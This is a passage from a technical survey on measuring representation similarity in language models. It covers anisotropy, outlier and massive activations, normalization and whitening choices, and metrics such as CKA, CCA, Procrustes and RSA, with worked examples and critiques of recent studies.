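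Parupudi then removed the top ten principal directions. In the nine models with the most concentrated variance, the rank correlation between cosine and the datasets' similarity labels rose from 0.32 to 0.42, and the alternatives lost 87% of their advantage. Removing ten random directions reduced that advantage by only 10%. The top directions may also contain useful information, and removing them made cosine slightly worse in the other ten models.

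### Emotion geometry in twelve models

Jeong (April 2026) ran into these problems in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, which compares how twelve models represent 21 emotions. The models have 1 to 8 billion parameters and include base and instruction-tuned versions from six families. For each emotion, Jeong averaged the last-token activations over several short passages, then subtracted the average over all 21 emotions. For each model, the cosines between the resulting vectors form a table of 210 distinct pairs. Two models have a high rank correlation if their tables rank the pairs of emotions in a similar order.

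Among the instruction-tuned models from five of the families, the correlations ranged from 0.74 to 0.92. The base version of Gemma-3 1B had correlations of only 0.17 to 0.25 with all eleven other models, including 0.19 with its instruction-tuned version. It also had the highest anisotropy, at 0.997. The instruction-tuned Mistral 7B had the lowest, at 0.491. Jeong computed these values from 20 short factual sentences, which probably resemble each other more than random tokens do.

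An obvious correction is to subtract a baseline from each model's table and divide by the table's standard deviation. Jeong tried this and realized that it can't work. For tables $X$ and $Y$, positive factors $a$ and $c$, and any constants $b$ and $e$,

$$\text{corr}(aX + b,\; cY + e) = \frac{ac\,\text{cov}(X, Y)}{a\,\sigma_X \cdot c\,\sigma_Y} = \text{corr}(X, Y)$$

Rank correlation is even less responsive, because it stays the same under any transformation that preserves the order of the entries, including nonlinear ones such as a logarithm. Rescaling the cosines after computing them therefore doesn't help.

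Correcting the activations can change which emotion vectors look most similar. Suppose three centered vectors are $A$ = (100, 2), $B$ = (100, −2) and $C$ = (−100, 2), and the two coordinates have standard deviations of 100 and 1. The raw cosine is 0.999 for $A$ and $B$ and −0.999 for $A$ and $C$. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation gives (1, 2), (1, −2) and (−1, 2), and the cosines become −0.6 and 0.6. Removing the dominant direction before computing cosines, which Jeong mentions but didn't test, could also reverse the order.

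Centering again would not help Gemma, because the emotion vectors already have their common mean removed. This also casts doubt on anisotropy as the direct cause of Gemma's correlations of about 0.20. Jeong attributes them to noise in a stream that points almost entirely one way, but subtracting the mean removes any offset common to all emotions before the cosines are computed. The entries of Gemma's table also have the largest standard deviation of the twelve, 0.333, compared with less than 0.13 in the base models of the five other families. A few high-variance coordinates could produce that spread, since they push cosines toward 1 and −1. If so, standardization would be a more promising remedy than centering.

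Numerical precision is another possible cause. Jeong ran the models in a 16-bit format, and Gemma's base version became unstable from about layer 12, though it was still stable at layer 9, which the comparison used. But this format stores numbers between 1,024 and 2,048 in steps of 1, so rounding can erase differences smaller than 1 at a coordinate with an offset of that size. No later correction could restore those differences, but repeating the measurement at higher precision might.

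High anisotropy is a reason to check a measurement, but not enough to discard it. Jeong recommends reporting each model's anisotropy and treating comparisons as unreliable when it exceeds 0.95, but this threshold is based on a single model family. In the data of Holmström and colleagues, Qwen3-8B and SmolLM3-3B had an average cosine of 0.99 and were among the best at applying training in English to other languages. Across the 21 models, the nearest-neighbor score still had a rank correlation of 0.90 with that ability.

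### Averaging over longer texts

Many comparisons average the activation vectors over a whole text before computing cosines. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, point out that the result then depends on the number of tokens. They model each token's vector as a common offset $\mu$ plus independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in each of $d$ coordinates. Averaging over $n$ tokens leaves the offset as it is and shrinks the noise by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$. For two texts with $m$ and $n$ tokens, the expected cosine is approximately

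$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \rho/m}\,\sqrt{1 + \rho/n}}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{\|\mu\|^2}$$

In the simulation, $d$ is 4,096, the offset has length 10 and $\sigma$ is 1, so $\rho$ is about 41. The formula then gives a cosine similarity of 0.02 for single tokens and 0.71 for averages over 100 tokens, although the vectors have no content.

Mitra and Kumar state that the effect grows with anisotropy, but $\rho$ gets smaller as the offset grows. The formula gives the following values for two texts of equal length:

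| Average cosine of single tokens | Averages over 10 tokens | Averages over 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 0.90 | 0.989 | 0.999 |

The changes are largest when the average cosine between single tokens is low. With strong anisotropy they are tiny, but so are all the other differences between cosines, so length can still largely determine a ranking.

An extreme first token has the opposite effect, because its weight in the average falls as the text gets longer. If every text starts with the same vector of length 1,000 and the other tokens have unrelated vectors of length 10, the expected cosine between two texts' averages falls from 0.99 at 100 tokens to 0.91 at 1,000.

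Mitra and Kumar tested the length effect on 164 programming problems with solutions in Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. They defined Python proximity as how much closer Python was to another language than the remaining languages were. In four code models, the ratio of the shortest to the longest solution explained 52 to 75% of the variation in Python proximity. In CodeLlama-7B, the standardized coefficient for this ratio was +0.86 with cosine and −0.37 with CKA. They conclude that Python looks like a hub by one metric and an outlier by the other.

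Their formula gives shorter texts lower cosines, so Python's short solutions should make it look less similar to other languages, not more similar as they argue. With $\rho$ at 41, a Python solution of 100 tokens would have a cosine of 0.77 with a Java solution of 200, while two 200-token solutions would have 0.83. Python's disadvantage disappears as the lengths become equal, which is why the formula predicts a positive coefficient. The coefficient describes how Python proximity changes with length, so its sign can't establish whether Python is a hub.

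The comparison with CKA also changes more than the metric, because Mitra and Kumar computed CKA without averaging and only on tokens that appear in both solutions. The reversal could therefore come partly from the choice of tokens. For English and French sentences in Mistral-7B, length explained 23% of the variation in cosine and less than 1% of the variation in CKA, but the average CKA there was 0.9997, which left hardly any variation to explain.

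Comparing texts with equal token counts avoids the length effect without changing the metric. If a constant offset causes the effect, subtracting the layer's mean vector before computing cosines should also remove it, because the formula's expected cosine is zero at every length when $\mu$ is zero.

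## Which corrections remove the distortion, and what does each discard?

A shared offset, an extreme token and a high-variance coordinate need different corrections. The order of the corrections also matters, because an extreme token distorts the means and standard deviations that several of them use.

### A matrix with three faults

The following matrix has nine tokens and four coordinates:

$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 100 & 0 & 1000 & 0 \\ 100 & 10 & 1 & 1 \\ 100 & 10 & 1 & -1 \\ 100 & 10 & -1 & 1 \\ 100 & 10 & -1 & -1 \\ 100 & -10 & 1 & 1 \\ 100 & -10 & 1 & -1 \\ 100 & -10 & -1 & 1 \\ 100 & -10 & -1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

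Every token has a value of 100 at the first coordinate, which is a shared offset. The first token also has a spike of 1,000 at the third coordinate. Among the other eight tokens, the second coordinate varies by ±10, while the third and fourth vary by only ±1.

Three ordinary tokens serve as a test: A = (100, 10, 1, 1), B = (100, 10, −1, −1) and C = (100, −10, 1, 1). A agrees with B on one of the three varying coordinates and with C on two. With the offset removed and these three coordinates scaled to equal size, A has a cosine similarity of −0.33 with B and 0.33 with C. The raw cosines are 1.00 and 0.98, so the tokens look nearly identical and B seems slightly closer to A than C does.

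| Correction | Offset | Spike | High-variance coordinate | Cosine A–B | Cosine A–C | First-component share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | present | present | present | 1.00 | 0.98 | 99.9% |
| Centering | replaced by another | present | present | 1.00 | 0.98 | 99.9% |
| Dropping the first token | present | removed | present | 1.00 | 0.98 | 98.0% |
| Unit length, or RMSNorm with gains of 1 | present | reduced | present | 1.00 | 0.98 | 95.2% |
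| Clipping at 3 standard deviations | present | present | present | 1.00 | 0.98 | 99.9% |
| Centering, then removing the top component | removed | removed | present | 0.98 | −0.98 | 99.0% |
| Standardization or whitening | mostly removed | reduced | removed | 0.05 | 0.05 | 33.3% |
| Dropping the first token, then centering | removed | removed | present | 0.96 | −0.96 | 98.0% |
| Dropping the first token, then standardization or whitening | removed | removed | removed | −0.33 | 0.33 | 33.3% |

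Standardization and whitening give the same result here only because the coordinates are uncorrelated. Centering sets the first coordinate to zero, and both methods leave it there because it has no variance to divide by.

### Why the spike has to go first

Centering leaves most of a spike in place. Here it also replaces the ordinary tokens' original offset with a new one, moving them to about −110 or −112 at the third coordinate. With 2,000 tokens, the new offset would be only −0.5, but that is still half the size of the ordinary values.

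Standardization fails less visibly. The spike gives the third coordinate a standard deviation of 314, and dividing by it leaves ordinary values of 1 and −1 only 0.006 apart. The same difference in the fourth coordinate becomes 2.1. The third coordinate therefore does little except distinguish the spike token from the others. The first-component share doesn't reveal this problem, because it is 33.3%, the ideal value for three equally important coordinates.

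A single spike of height $h$ among $n$ tokens produces a standard deviation of roughly $h/\sqrt{n}$, so adding tokens reduces it only slowly. With 2,000 tokens, the standard deviation is still 22, and dividing by it shrinks ordinary values of ±1 to ±0.04.

The same inflation weakens clipping at three standard deviations, the test that Chakraborty and colleagues used. This clipping changes nothing in the example, because none of the nine tokens' values can lie more than √8, or about 2.83, standard deviations from the mean. Medians are much less sensitive to outliers. The third coordinate has a median of 1 and a median absolute deviation of 2, so clipping at three median absolute deviations from the median lowers the spike to 7.

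Dropping the token avoids these problems if the rule for identifying it works. A rule based on position misses spikes at punctuation, and one based on norm can miss a spike when the offset is large. If the spike were 400, its token would have a norm of 412, only 4.1 times the norm of an ordinary token, even though the varying part of ordinary tokens has a length of just 10. Subtracting each coordinate's median before measuring norms makes the spike stand out.

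Dropping tokens also discards whatever they contribute to the model, such as their role as attention sinks. When comparing two models, a token dropped from one must also be dropped from the other, or the rows no longer match.

### What scaling and component removal leave behind

Scaling each token to unit length limits how much one token can contribute to the variance. This hardly helps in the small matrix, because one token in nine still points in a very different direction. But among 2,000 tokens, it would cut the spike's share of the variance from about 83% to 8%. Cosine similarities don't change, since they don't depend on length. The correction discards the norm, which indicates how much later blocks can change the vector's direction.

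RMSNorm does the same, apart from a constant factor, before its gains are applied. The gains can then shrink the high-variance coordinate or enlarge it further. Outliers also affect the normalized vectors. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* notes that the divisor depends on all coordinates, so a small relative error at an outlier dimension shifts every other coordinate. The study therefore fixes outlier dimensions at their measured values when predicting average token vectors from layer to layer. It selects coordinates whose root mean square exceeds 15 times the layer's median, at most about 1% of coordinates in each model.

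The effect of removing the top component depends on whether the matrix contains a spike. With the spike, the top component is the third coordinate, so removing it also deletes that coordinate's ordinary signal and leaves the high-variance coordinate dominant. Without the spike, the top component is the second coordinate, and removing it after centering gives cosines of −1 for A and B and 1 for A and C. If only one of two models has a spike, the same correction can therefore delete a few extreme values from that model and a property of every token from the other.

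### Standardization depends on the coordinates

Standardization works only if the excess variance lies along single coordinates. Suppose two uncorrelated coordinates have variances of 100 and 1. Standardization makes both variances 1, and the first principal component's share of the variance falls from 99% to 50%. If the data are first rotated by 45 degrees, both coordinates have a variance of 50.5, so standardization divides them by the same number and the share stays at 99%.

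The two clouds could come from equivalent versions of one model. In practice standardization works better than this suggests, because trained models tend to put their extreme values on particular coordinates. But someone comparing a released model with a rotated copy, such as one prepared for 4-bit arithmetic, could find a difference that standardization created.

Whitening avoids this dependence. Shu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection*, write it as

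$$\tilde{x} = (x - \mu)\,U\Lambda^{-1/2}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean, the columns of $U$ are the principal components and $\Lambda$ holds the variances along them. Multiplying by $U$ expresses the vector in terms of these components, and $\Lambda^{-1/2}$ divides each one by its standard deviation. Rotating the original activations changes $U$ to match, so distances and cosines after whitening stay the same.

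### Whitening needs many samples

Whitening gives the weakest direction as much weight as the strongest, even if the weakest contains only noise. It also discards all information about which directions were strong. With too few tokens, it discards everything else too. If $n$ tokens have linearly independent vectors, whitening them with their own statistics, over all directions with nonzero variance, makes every pair's cosine similarity equal to

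$$-\frac{1}{n-1}$$

For 1,000 tokens in a model of width 4,096, that is −0.001 for every pair, whatever the texts were about.

Reliable whitening requires many more tokens than coordinates. Suppose the true variance is 1 in all 4,096 directions. With 8,192 independent samples, random matrix theory predicts that the smallest estimated variance will be about $(1-\sqrt{4096/8192})^2$, or 0.09. Whitening new tokens with this estimate would multiply their variance in that direction by about 12. With 500,000 samples, the factor is only 1.2.

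Shu and colleagues fitted their whitening on 500,000 examples. They used Llama-2-7B activations to select training data by cosine similarity to sample test questions, then trained a 16-billion-parameter model on the selection. In a separate test of seven settings from 128 to all 4,096 dimensions, keeping 768 worked best, so full whitening was not the best choice even with many samples.

The main results also allow a comparison with unwhitened activations from the same encoder. Selecting 70,000 of 2 million examples with raw cosine similarity gave an average benchmark score of 82.60, about the same as the 82.58 for random selection. With whitening, the reported average was 83.96, but this uses the better of two settings, 512 or 1,024 dimensions, for each benchmark. With one setting throughout, the averages are 83.27 and 82.97, which reduces the gain over raw similarity from 1.36 points to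 0.67 or 0.37. When 100,000 examples were selected, whitening with 512 dimensions gave 82.00, slightly less than the 82.28 without whitening. Whitening with fewer dimensions may well help in this task, but the evidence is weaker than the 83.96 average suggests, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of whitening from that of dropping dimensions.

### Statistics from the wrong corpus

Means and variances depend on the texts used to compute them. If a researcher computes an average offset of 100 on prose and subtracts it from code tokens whose offset is 120, an offset of 20 remains. With ordinary parts of length 10, as in the example, unrelated code tokens would still have an average cosine similarity of about 0.8. Centering each corpus on its own mean removes this offset, but it also erases any average difference between prose and code, which may be what the researcher wants to measure.

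*The Elephant in the Question* (2026), which moves activation vectors between layers of models that process both text and pictures, shows one way to handle these choices. It takes its means from 64 plain-text passages, adds 40 more to estimate the spread of each coordinate, and keeps these statistics fixed for all picture tasks. This prevents the correction from adapting to the test items, but it assumes that statistics from text suit pictures. The study also leaves out the first four tokens of each passage, where spikes are likely. To avoid dividing by values near zero, it raises any variance below 1% of the layer's median to that level, so no divisor falls below a tenth of the median standard deviation.

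### Do outliers carry information?

The main objection to all these corrections is that they may remove something the model needs. In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) disabled two outlier dimensions in BERT, a 2018 language model, by setting 48 of its 110 million parameters to zero. The model's accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another fell from 84.5% to 58.4%, while disabling two random dimensions had no effect. The size of the outlier values also correlated with how often the token occurs in the training data, most strongly in the early layers for one dimension and in the middle layers for the other. But they also cite an earlier finding that a model recovers fully if the outliers are removed before fine-tuning, which suggests that other dimensions can take over.

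Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, fine-tuned eight small models on five yes-or-no language tasks, then predicted each answer by checking whether the coordinate with the highest variance was above or below a threshold. Using this one coordinate instead of the full model lowered GPT-2's average score only from 81.9 to 79.7, but lowered RoBERTa's from 88.2 to 71.2. The highest-variance coordinate was not always the best one. On one task, BERT's highest-variance coordinate lost 23% of the full model's performance, while its fifth-highest lost less than 1%. Fine-tuning may have put the task information into these coordinates, so the experiment doesn't show that they held it beforehand.

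Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) later tested eight larger models without fine-tuning in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*. In each model's last layer, they found between 4 and 38 coordinates whose typical value is among the most extreme 1% of all values, and set them to zero. Next-token accuracy fell from 49.9% to 32.2% in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 43.0% to 34.3% in Pythia-12B. It barely changed in Gemma-9B (48.4% to 48.0%) or OPT-13B (42.7% to 42.5%). Zeroing the same number of random coordinates never lowered accuracy by more than 0.1%.

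In most of the models, these outlier coordinates favor common tokens such as "the". Without them, Pythia-12B predicted 11,116 distinct tokens instead of 7,504. Part of this effect could come from removing a constant push toward common words, since some coordinates are always large. But the values at many of these coordinates also rise or fall with the frequency of the predicted token, so they don't act only as constants. Puccetti and colleagues had seen the opposite in BERT, which predicted more common tokens without its outliers. Macocco and colleagues suggest that differences in the type of model and the definition of an outlier may explain this.

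### Removing and reporting separately

These experiments provide only limited evidence about normalization, because zeroing a coordinate inside the model changes what later computations receive, while standardizing a recorded matrix changes only the researcher's copy. A model's need for a coordinate doesn't justify letting that coordinate account for 99% of a distance, but a comparison that removes it leaves out something the model uses.

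A researcher can resolve this by splitting the activations and reporting each part separately. In the small matrix, the squares of all the entries add up to 1,090,816. The spike accounts for 91.7% of this sum, the offset for 8.3%, the high-variance coordinate for 0.07% and the ordinary values at the last two coordinates for 0.0015%. A similarity score for the whole matrix barely reflects those ordinary values, while a score computed only on them omits the spike. Two models could agree closely on the spike but not on the ordinary values, or the reverse, and only separate scores would show it.

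Such a report would give the position and size of the extreme values, the length of the mean vector and the largest coordinate variances, then show the comparison with and without them. The choice of correction matters little if both versions support the same conclusion, and any difference between their conclusions is a result worth reporting.

### Recent studies that tested the choice

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) tries to use a model's activations to identify the correct answer it is concealing. On Gemma-3, the method appeared to work only after standardization, which raised its recognition score from 0.389 to 0.735. Someone who used only raw activations might have concluded that Gemma-3 hardly represents the answers.

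*Grounding Probes* (2026) explains how scale affects a probe trained with a penalty on squared weights. A coordinate with a standard deviation of 10 needs only a tenth of the weight to have the same effect as one with a standard deviation of 1, so it incurs a hundredth of the penalty. The probe therefore relies more on high-variance coordinates, even if they are no more useful.

Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared 44 vision and language models in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*. They reduced the activations to 500 principal components, whitened them, and fitted one rotation or reflection per pair of models. They fitted all three steps on 10,000 items and tested them on others. For pairs of language models, the average cosine similarity across models was 0.73 for the difference between two inputs' vectors and 0.36 for the vectors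 themselves. They conclude that models share directions between inputs more than positions.

Offsets probably account for much of that gap. After whitening, Shang and colleagues add each model's transformed mean back to its vectors. The means cancel when one vector is subtracted from another, but they remain in the comparison of positions. Without them, the two measures should roughly agree. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the centered vectors of input $i$ in the two models, then for independent inputs $i$ and $j$

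$$\frac{E[(a_i-a_j)\cdot(b_i-b_j)]}{E\|a_i-a_j\|^2} = \frac{2\,E[a_i\cdot b_i]}{2\,E\|a_i\|^2} = \frac{E[a_i\cdot b_i]}{E\|a_i\|^2}$$

and whitening to the same number of dimensions gives both models the same average squared length.

The similarity of differences also depended on the number of components. It was 0.84 with 20 or 100 components and 0.73 with 500, as one would expect if whitening amplifies weak directions that the models share less. Shang and colleagues justify whitening with constructed two-dimensional examples. In one, the data contain no information about the second of two concepts, yet a model that adds the two concepts' effects explains 99.1% of the raw variance. After whitening, it explains 56.4%. They did not repeat the comparison of real models without whitening, so whitening's effect on that comparison is unknown.

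Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, did report both versions. They split the activations for words such as "walk" into a part specific to the word, a part specific to its use as a noun or verb, and an interaction between the two. They then measured how much of the word part lies along the noun–verb direction, with and without dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation:

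| Model | Overlap, raw | Overlap, standardized | Interaction share, raw | Interaction share, standardized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyLM 125M | 0.0053 | 0.0052 | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| BabyLM 350M | 0.0061 | 0.0056 | 0.122 | 0.122 |
| BabyLM 1.3B | 0.0036 | 0.0035 | 0.104 | 0.104 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.0081 | 0.0058 | 0.228 | 0.231 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.0195 | 0.0067 | 0.242 | 0.244 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.0234 | 0.0055 | 0.238 | 0.242 |

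The raw overlap in Pythia 1.4B is 6.5 times that in BabyLM 1.3B, but the standardized overlap is only 1.6 times as large. Raw overlap also grows with model size in Pythia, but standardization removes that trend. Standardization hardly changes the interaction share in any model, so the finding that this share is about twice as large in Pythia as in BabyLM doesn't depend on the correction.

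## Which similarity metrics can compare two models?

Two models' activation matrices have no shared coordinates, so researchers compare them with metrics that require only that matching rows come from the same input. These metrics can give completely different results for the same pair of models, because they are unaffected by different changes to the activations and weight high-variance directions differently. Below, $X$ and $Y$ are two models' activation matrices for the same $n$ inputs, with each column's mean subtracted.

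### Five metrics on one pair of models

The four-token matrix with rows (1, 1), (5, 5), (2, 4) and (4, 2) can serve as the first model. After centering, it becomes the $X$ below. The second model's matrix $Y$ halves every vector's component along (1, 1) and doubles its component along (1, −1):

$$X = \begin{pmatrix} -2 & -2 \\ 2 & 2 \\ -1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Y = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \\ -2 & 2 \\ 2 & -2 \end{pmatrix}$$

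*Linear CKA* multiplies every pair of input vectors within each model, which gives two tables of inner products, $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$. The score is the cosine similarity of the two tables, treated as long vectors. Kornblith and colleagues write it in an equivalent form that is faster to compute when there are many inputs:

$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

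Here $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. In the example, CKA is 128/272, or 0.47.

*Canonical correlation analysis* (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of $X$'s coordinates and a weighted sum of $Y$'s coordinates that correlate as strongly as possible across inputs. It then looks for the next such pair, uncorrelated with the ones before, and so on. The score is the average of the $m$ correlations:

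$$\bar\rho = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \rho_i$$

It is 1 in the example, because an invertible linear map turns $X$ into $Y$. Small directions count as much as large ones, so noise can dominate the average, and two variants try to prevent this. SVCCA first keeps only enough principal components to explain a fixed share of the variance. With a threshold of 99% it keeps both components here and gives 1. With a threshold of 75% it keeps one component per model and gives 0, because the main component separates tokens 1 and 2 in $X$ but tokens 3 and 4 in $Y$. PWCCA keeps everything but takes a weighted average:

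$$\rho_{\text{PW}} = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i \rho_i}{\sum_i \alpha_i}, \qquad \alpha_i = \sum_j |h_i \cdot x_j|$$

where $h_i$ contains the values of the $i$-th weighted sum for all inputs and $x_j$ is column $j$ of $X$. All the correlations are 1 in the example, so PWCCA is also 1.

*Orthogonal Procrustes distance* rotates or reflects one matrix to fit the other as closely as possible and measures what remains:

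$$d^2 = \min_{R^\top R = I}\|Y - XR\|_F^2 = \|X\|_F^2 + \|Y\|_F^2 - 2\,\|X^\top Y\|_*$$

The last term contains the sum of the singular values of $X^\top Y$. If the models have different widths, one can pad the narrower matrix with zeros. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) first divides each matrix by its Frobenius norm, so that $d^2$ lies between 0 and 2. In the example, $d^2$ is 0.4, which gives a similarity of $1 - d^2/2 = 0.8$.

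*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) comes from neuroscience. It computes the distance between every pair of inputs in each model and then correlates the two lists of distances, usually by rank:

$$\text{RSA}(X, Y) = \text{rank corr}_{i<j}\big(\|x_i - x_j\|,\ \|y_i - y_j\|\big)$$

Here $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the two models' vectors for input $i$. The example gives −1 because the pair farthest apart in $X$ is the closest in $Y$ and vice versa, and the other four pairs tie.

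*Mutual nearest neighbors* compares only the $k$ inputs closest to each input:

$$\text{MNN}_k = \frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|N_k^X(i) \cap N_k^Y(i)\big|$$

With $k = 1$, the example gives 0 because no token's nearest neighbors in $X$ match those in $Y$. For instance, token 1 is closest to tokens 3 and 4 in $X$ but to token 2 in $Y$.

| Metric | Score in the example | Ignores overall scale | Ignores rotation | Ignores any invertible linear map |
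|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.47 | yes | yes | no |
| CCA | 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| SVCCA | 1 or 0 | yes | yes | only if the kept subspace stays the same |
| PWCCA | 1 | yes | no | no |
| Procrustes similarity, normalized | 0.80 | yes | yes | no |
| RSA (Euclidean distances, ranked) | −1 | yes | yes | no |
| Mutual nearest neighbors | 0 | yes | yes | no |

### Which of these fit a transformer

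Rotating or uniformly rescaling a transformer's residual stream can leave its behavior unchanged, but stretching some directions more than others generally changes it. CKA, normalized Procrustes, RSA and mutual nearest neighbors are therefore suitable metrics, because they are invariant to roughly the same changes as the model's behavior.

CCA ignores too much because, as Kornblith and colleagues point out, a metric of this kind can't distinguish two networks that match only in their largest components from two that match only in their smallest. They consider the large components informative because networks trained from different random seeds develop similar ones. PWCCA's score can change when the first model is replaced with a rotated copy that gives the same outputs, a difference the metric should ignore. This happens because its weights add up absolute values one coordinate at a time.

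The other metrics don't fit perfectly either. In a LayerNorm model, the component of the stream along (1, 1, …, 1) has no effect on the output, but it contributes to every inner product and distance. A model and a converted copy without this component could therefore get a CKA below 1. RSA also loses its invariance to rotation if the researcher measures dissimilarity by correlation across coordinates, as neuroscientists often do, because this subtracts each vector's own mean. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) explains that, with suitable distances, overall scale cancels in the ranking step of RSA and the normalization step of CKA.

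A metric's name doesn't fully specify how to compute it. Cloos, Yang and Cueva (2024), in *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field*, found 12 variants of CKA in the code of five studies. These differ in how they compare inputs, how they estimate the numerator and denominator, and whether they convert the result to an angle. The variants gave widely different scores for the same two datasets, and no simple rescaling turned one variant's scores into another's.

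### How one extreme token decides CKA

CKA can also be written in terms of principal components, as in Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*:

$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\sum_i\sum_j \lambda_i\,\mu_j\,(u_i \cdot v_j)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j \mu_j^2}}$$

The vector $u_i$ contains the value of $X$'s $i$-th component for each input, scaled so that the vector has length 1, and $\lambda_i$ is proportional to the variance along that component. $v_j$ and $\mu_j$ are defined the same way for $Y$. If one component dominates in both models, CKA is close to $(u_1 \cdot v_1)^2$.

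A token with a massive activation creates such a component. The vector $u_1$ is then close to 1 at that token and close to 0 everywhere else. If the same token also has a massive activation in the other model, $v_1$ is nearly the same vector, so the score approaches 1. The direction of the token's activation vector in each model doesn't affect this, and neither do the activations of the other tokens.

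Let $s$ be the squared height of the spike, and let $R$ be the Frobenius norm of the inner-product table of the ordinary activations, which for simplicity is the same in both models. Let $c$ be the CKA of the ordinary activations alone. If the spikes are at right angles to everything else and occur on the same token, then, leaving out small terms,

$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{s^2 + cR^2}{s^2 + R^2}$$

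which tends to 1 as $s$ grows, even if $c$ is 0. If only one model has the spike, the score is

$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{sq + cR^2}{R\sqrt{s^2 + R^2}} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{q}{R}$$

where $q$ is the squared length of the same token's ordinary vector in the other model. The limit doesn't contain $c$, so the score becomes low even if the two models agree perfectly on all ordinary activations.

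For example, if 1,000 tokens have ordinary vectors of length 10, spread evenly over 100 directions, then $q$ is 100 and $R$ is 1,000 × 100/√100, or 10,000.

| Extreme token | Ordinary activations | CKA | Procrustes similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | unrelated | 0 | 0 |
| Same token in both models, spike of 100 | unrelated | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Same token in both models, spike of 1,000 | unrelated | 0.9999 | 0.91 |
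| None | identical | 1 | 1 |
| One model only, spike of 1,000 | identical | 0.02 | 0.33 |
| Different tokens, spikes of 1,000 | identical | 0.0003 | 0.11 |

A spike of 100 holds only 9% of the total variance, but it raises CKA from 0 to 0.5. CKA multiplies variances together, so large components affect it by more than their share of the variance. Procrustes similarity follows that share more closely, but a spike of 1,000 still dominates it. RSA with ranked distances would change by less than 0.01 in all these cases, because only 0.2% of the token pairs include any given token.

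In real data, many texts each contribute a token with extreme activations. If the matrices include the first token of every text, CKA between two models with massive activations may mostly reflect which rows are first tokens. Llama 2 7B has massive activations, but Owen and colleagues found none in OLMo-2-7B, so including first tokens could make the CKA score between these two models fall sharply.

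*LastOPD* (Yang, Fang et al., 2026) reports a CKA of 0.99 between the middle layers of Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B, although the models score 24.5% and 82.9% on MATH-500, a set of competition math problems. The paper attributes the inflated CKA to a few coordinates with massive activations. Excluding these coordinates lowered a related measure, the cosine similarity between paired layers after a linear projection, from 0.88 to 0.29.

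Some researchers now routinely remove such coordinates. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026), which compares a model's activations on clean and altered texts, drops the five coordinates with the highest variance on the clean texts before computing CKA. Selecting coordinates from the clean texts alone can miss one that becomes extreme only on the altered texts. Comparing two different models would also require a separate list of coordinates to drop for each model.

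### What earlier work had already found

Researchers found this problem in image classifiers before language models. Nguyen and colleagues (2020) found that very wide or deep networks contain long runs of layers with pairwise CKA close to 1, which they called a block structure. A single principal component accounted for most of the variance in these layers, and removing it nearly eliminated the blocks.

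Two years later, *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022) traced the component to a small group of images with unusually large activations. These images had blue backgrounds in one training run and white backgrounds in another run of the same architecture. Leaving out the 10% of images with the largest values on the component removed the blocks in all three runs examined, and in one run 1% was enough. The extreme inputs differed between the two networks, which explains why layers within one network looked nearly identical while the same layers of two networks looked very different.

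Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved a more general result. They compare a set of points with a copy in which one group has moved relative to the rest. Let $S$ be that group, with a share $\rho$ of at most half the points. As the distance moved grows,

$$\text{CKA} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\|\text{mean of } S\|^2}{\text{mean of } \|x\|^2}\cdot\sqrt{\text{PR}}$$

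where PR is the participation ratio of the original points. For one token out of 1,000 in the numerical case above, this is (1/999) × 1 × 10, or 0.01, the same limit as $q/R$.

CKA can fall sharply when a group of points moves, even if the group isn't an outlier. Davari and colleagues placed 10,000 points in each of two clouds and moved one cloud away from the other. CKA soon fell below 0.2, although nothing had changed within either cloud. They then moved one class of an image classifier's activations in a direction that didn't cross the boundaries between classes. CKA fell to almost 0, while a single linear classifier still sorted both versions with over 90% accuracy. Moving one point out of 10,000 also lowered CKA substantially, but only when the point moved very far.

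CKA can also miss changes that matter. Ding and colleagues deleted principal components from the last layer of BERT, starting with the smallest, and compared the result with the original. Their baseline was the difference between BERT models trained from different random seeds. The difference measured by CKA exceeded this baseline only after they had deleted 97% of the components. By then, a sentiment probe's accuracy had dropped from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. Procrustes distance exceeded its baseline after about 85% of the components were deleted, when accuracy was 70%, and PWCCA after about 55%, when accuracy was 75%.

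The formulas show why. If one keeps only the $k$ largest of a matrix's components, its similarity to the original is

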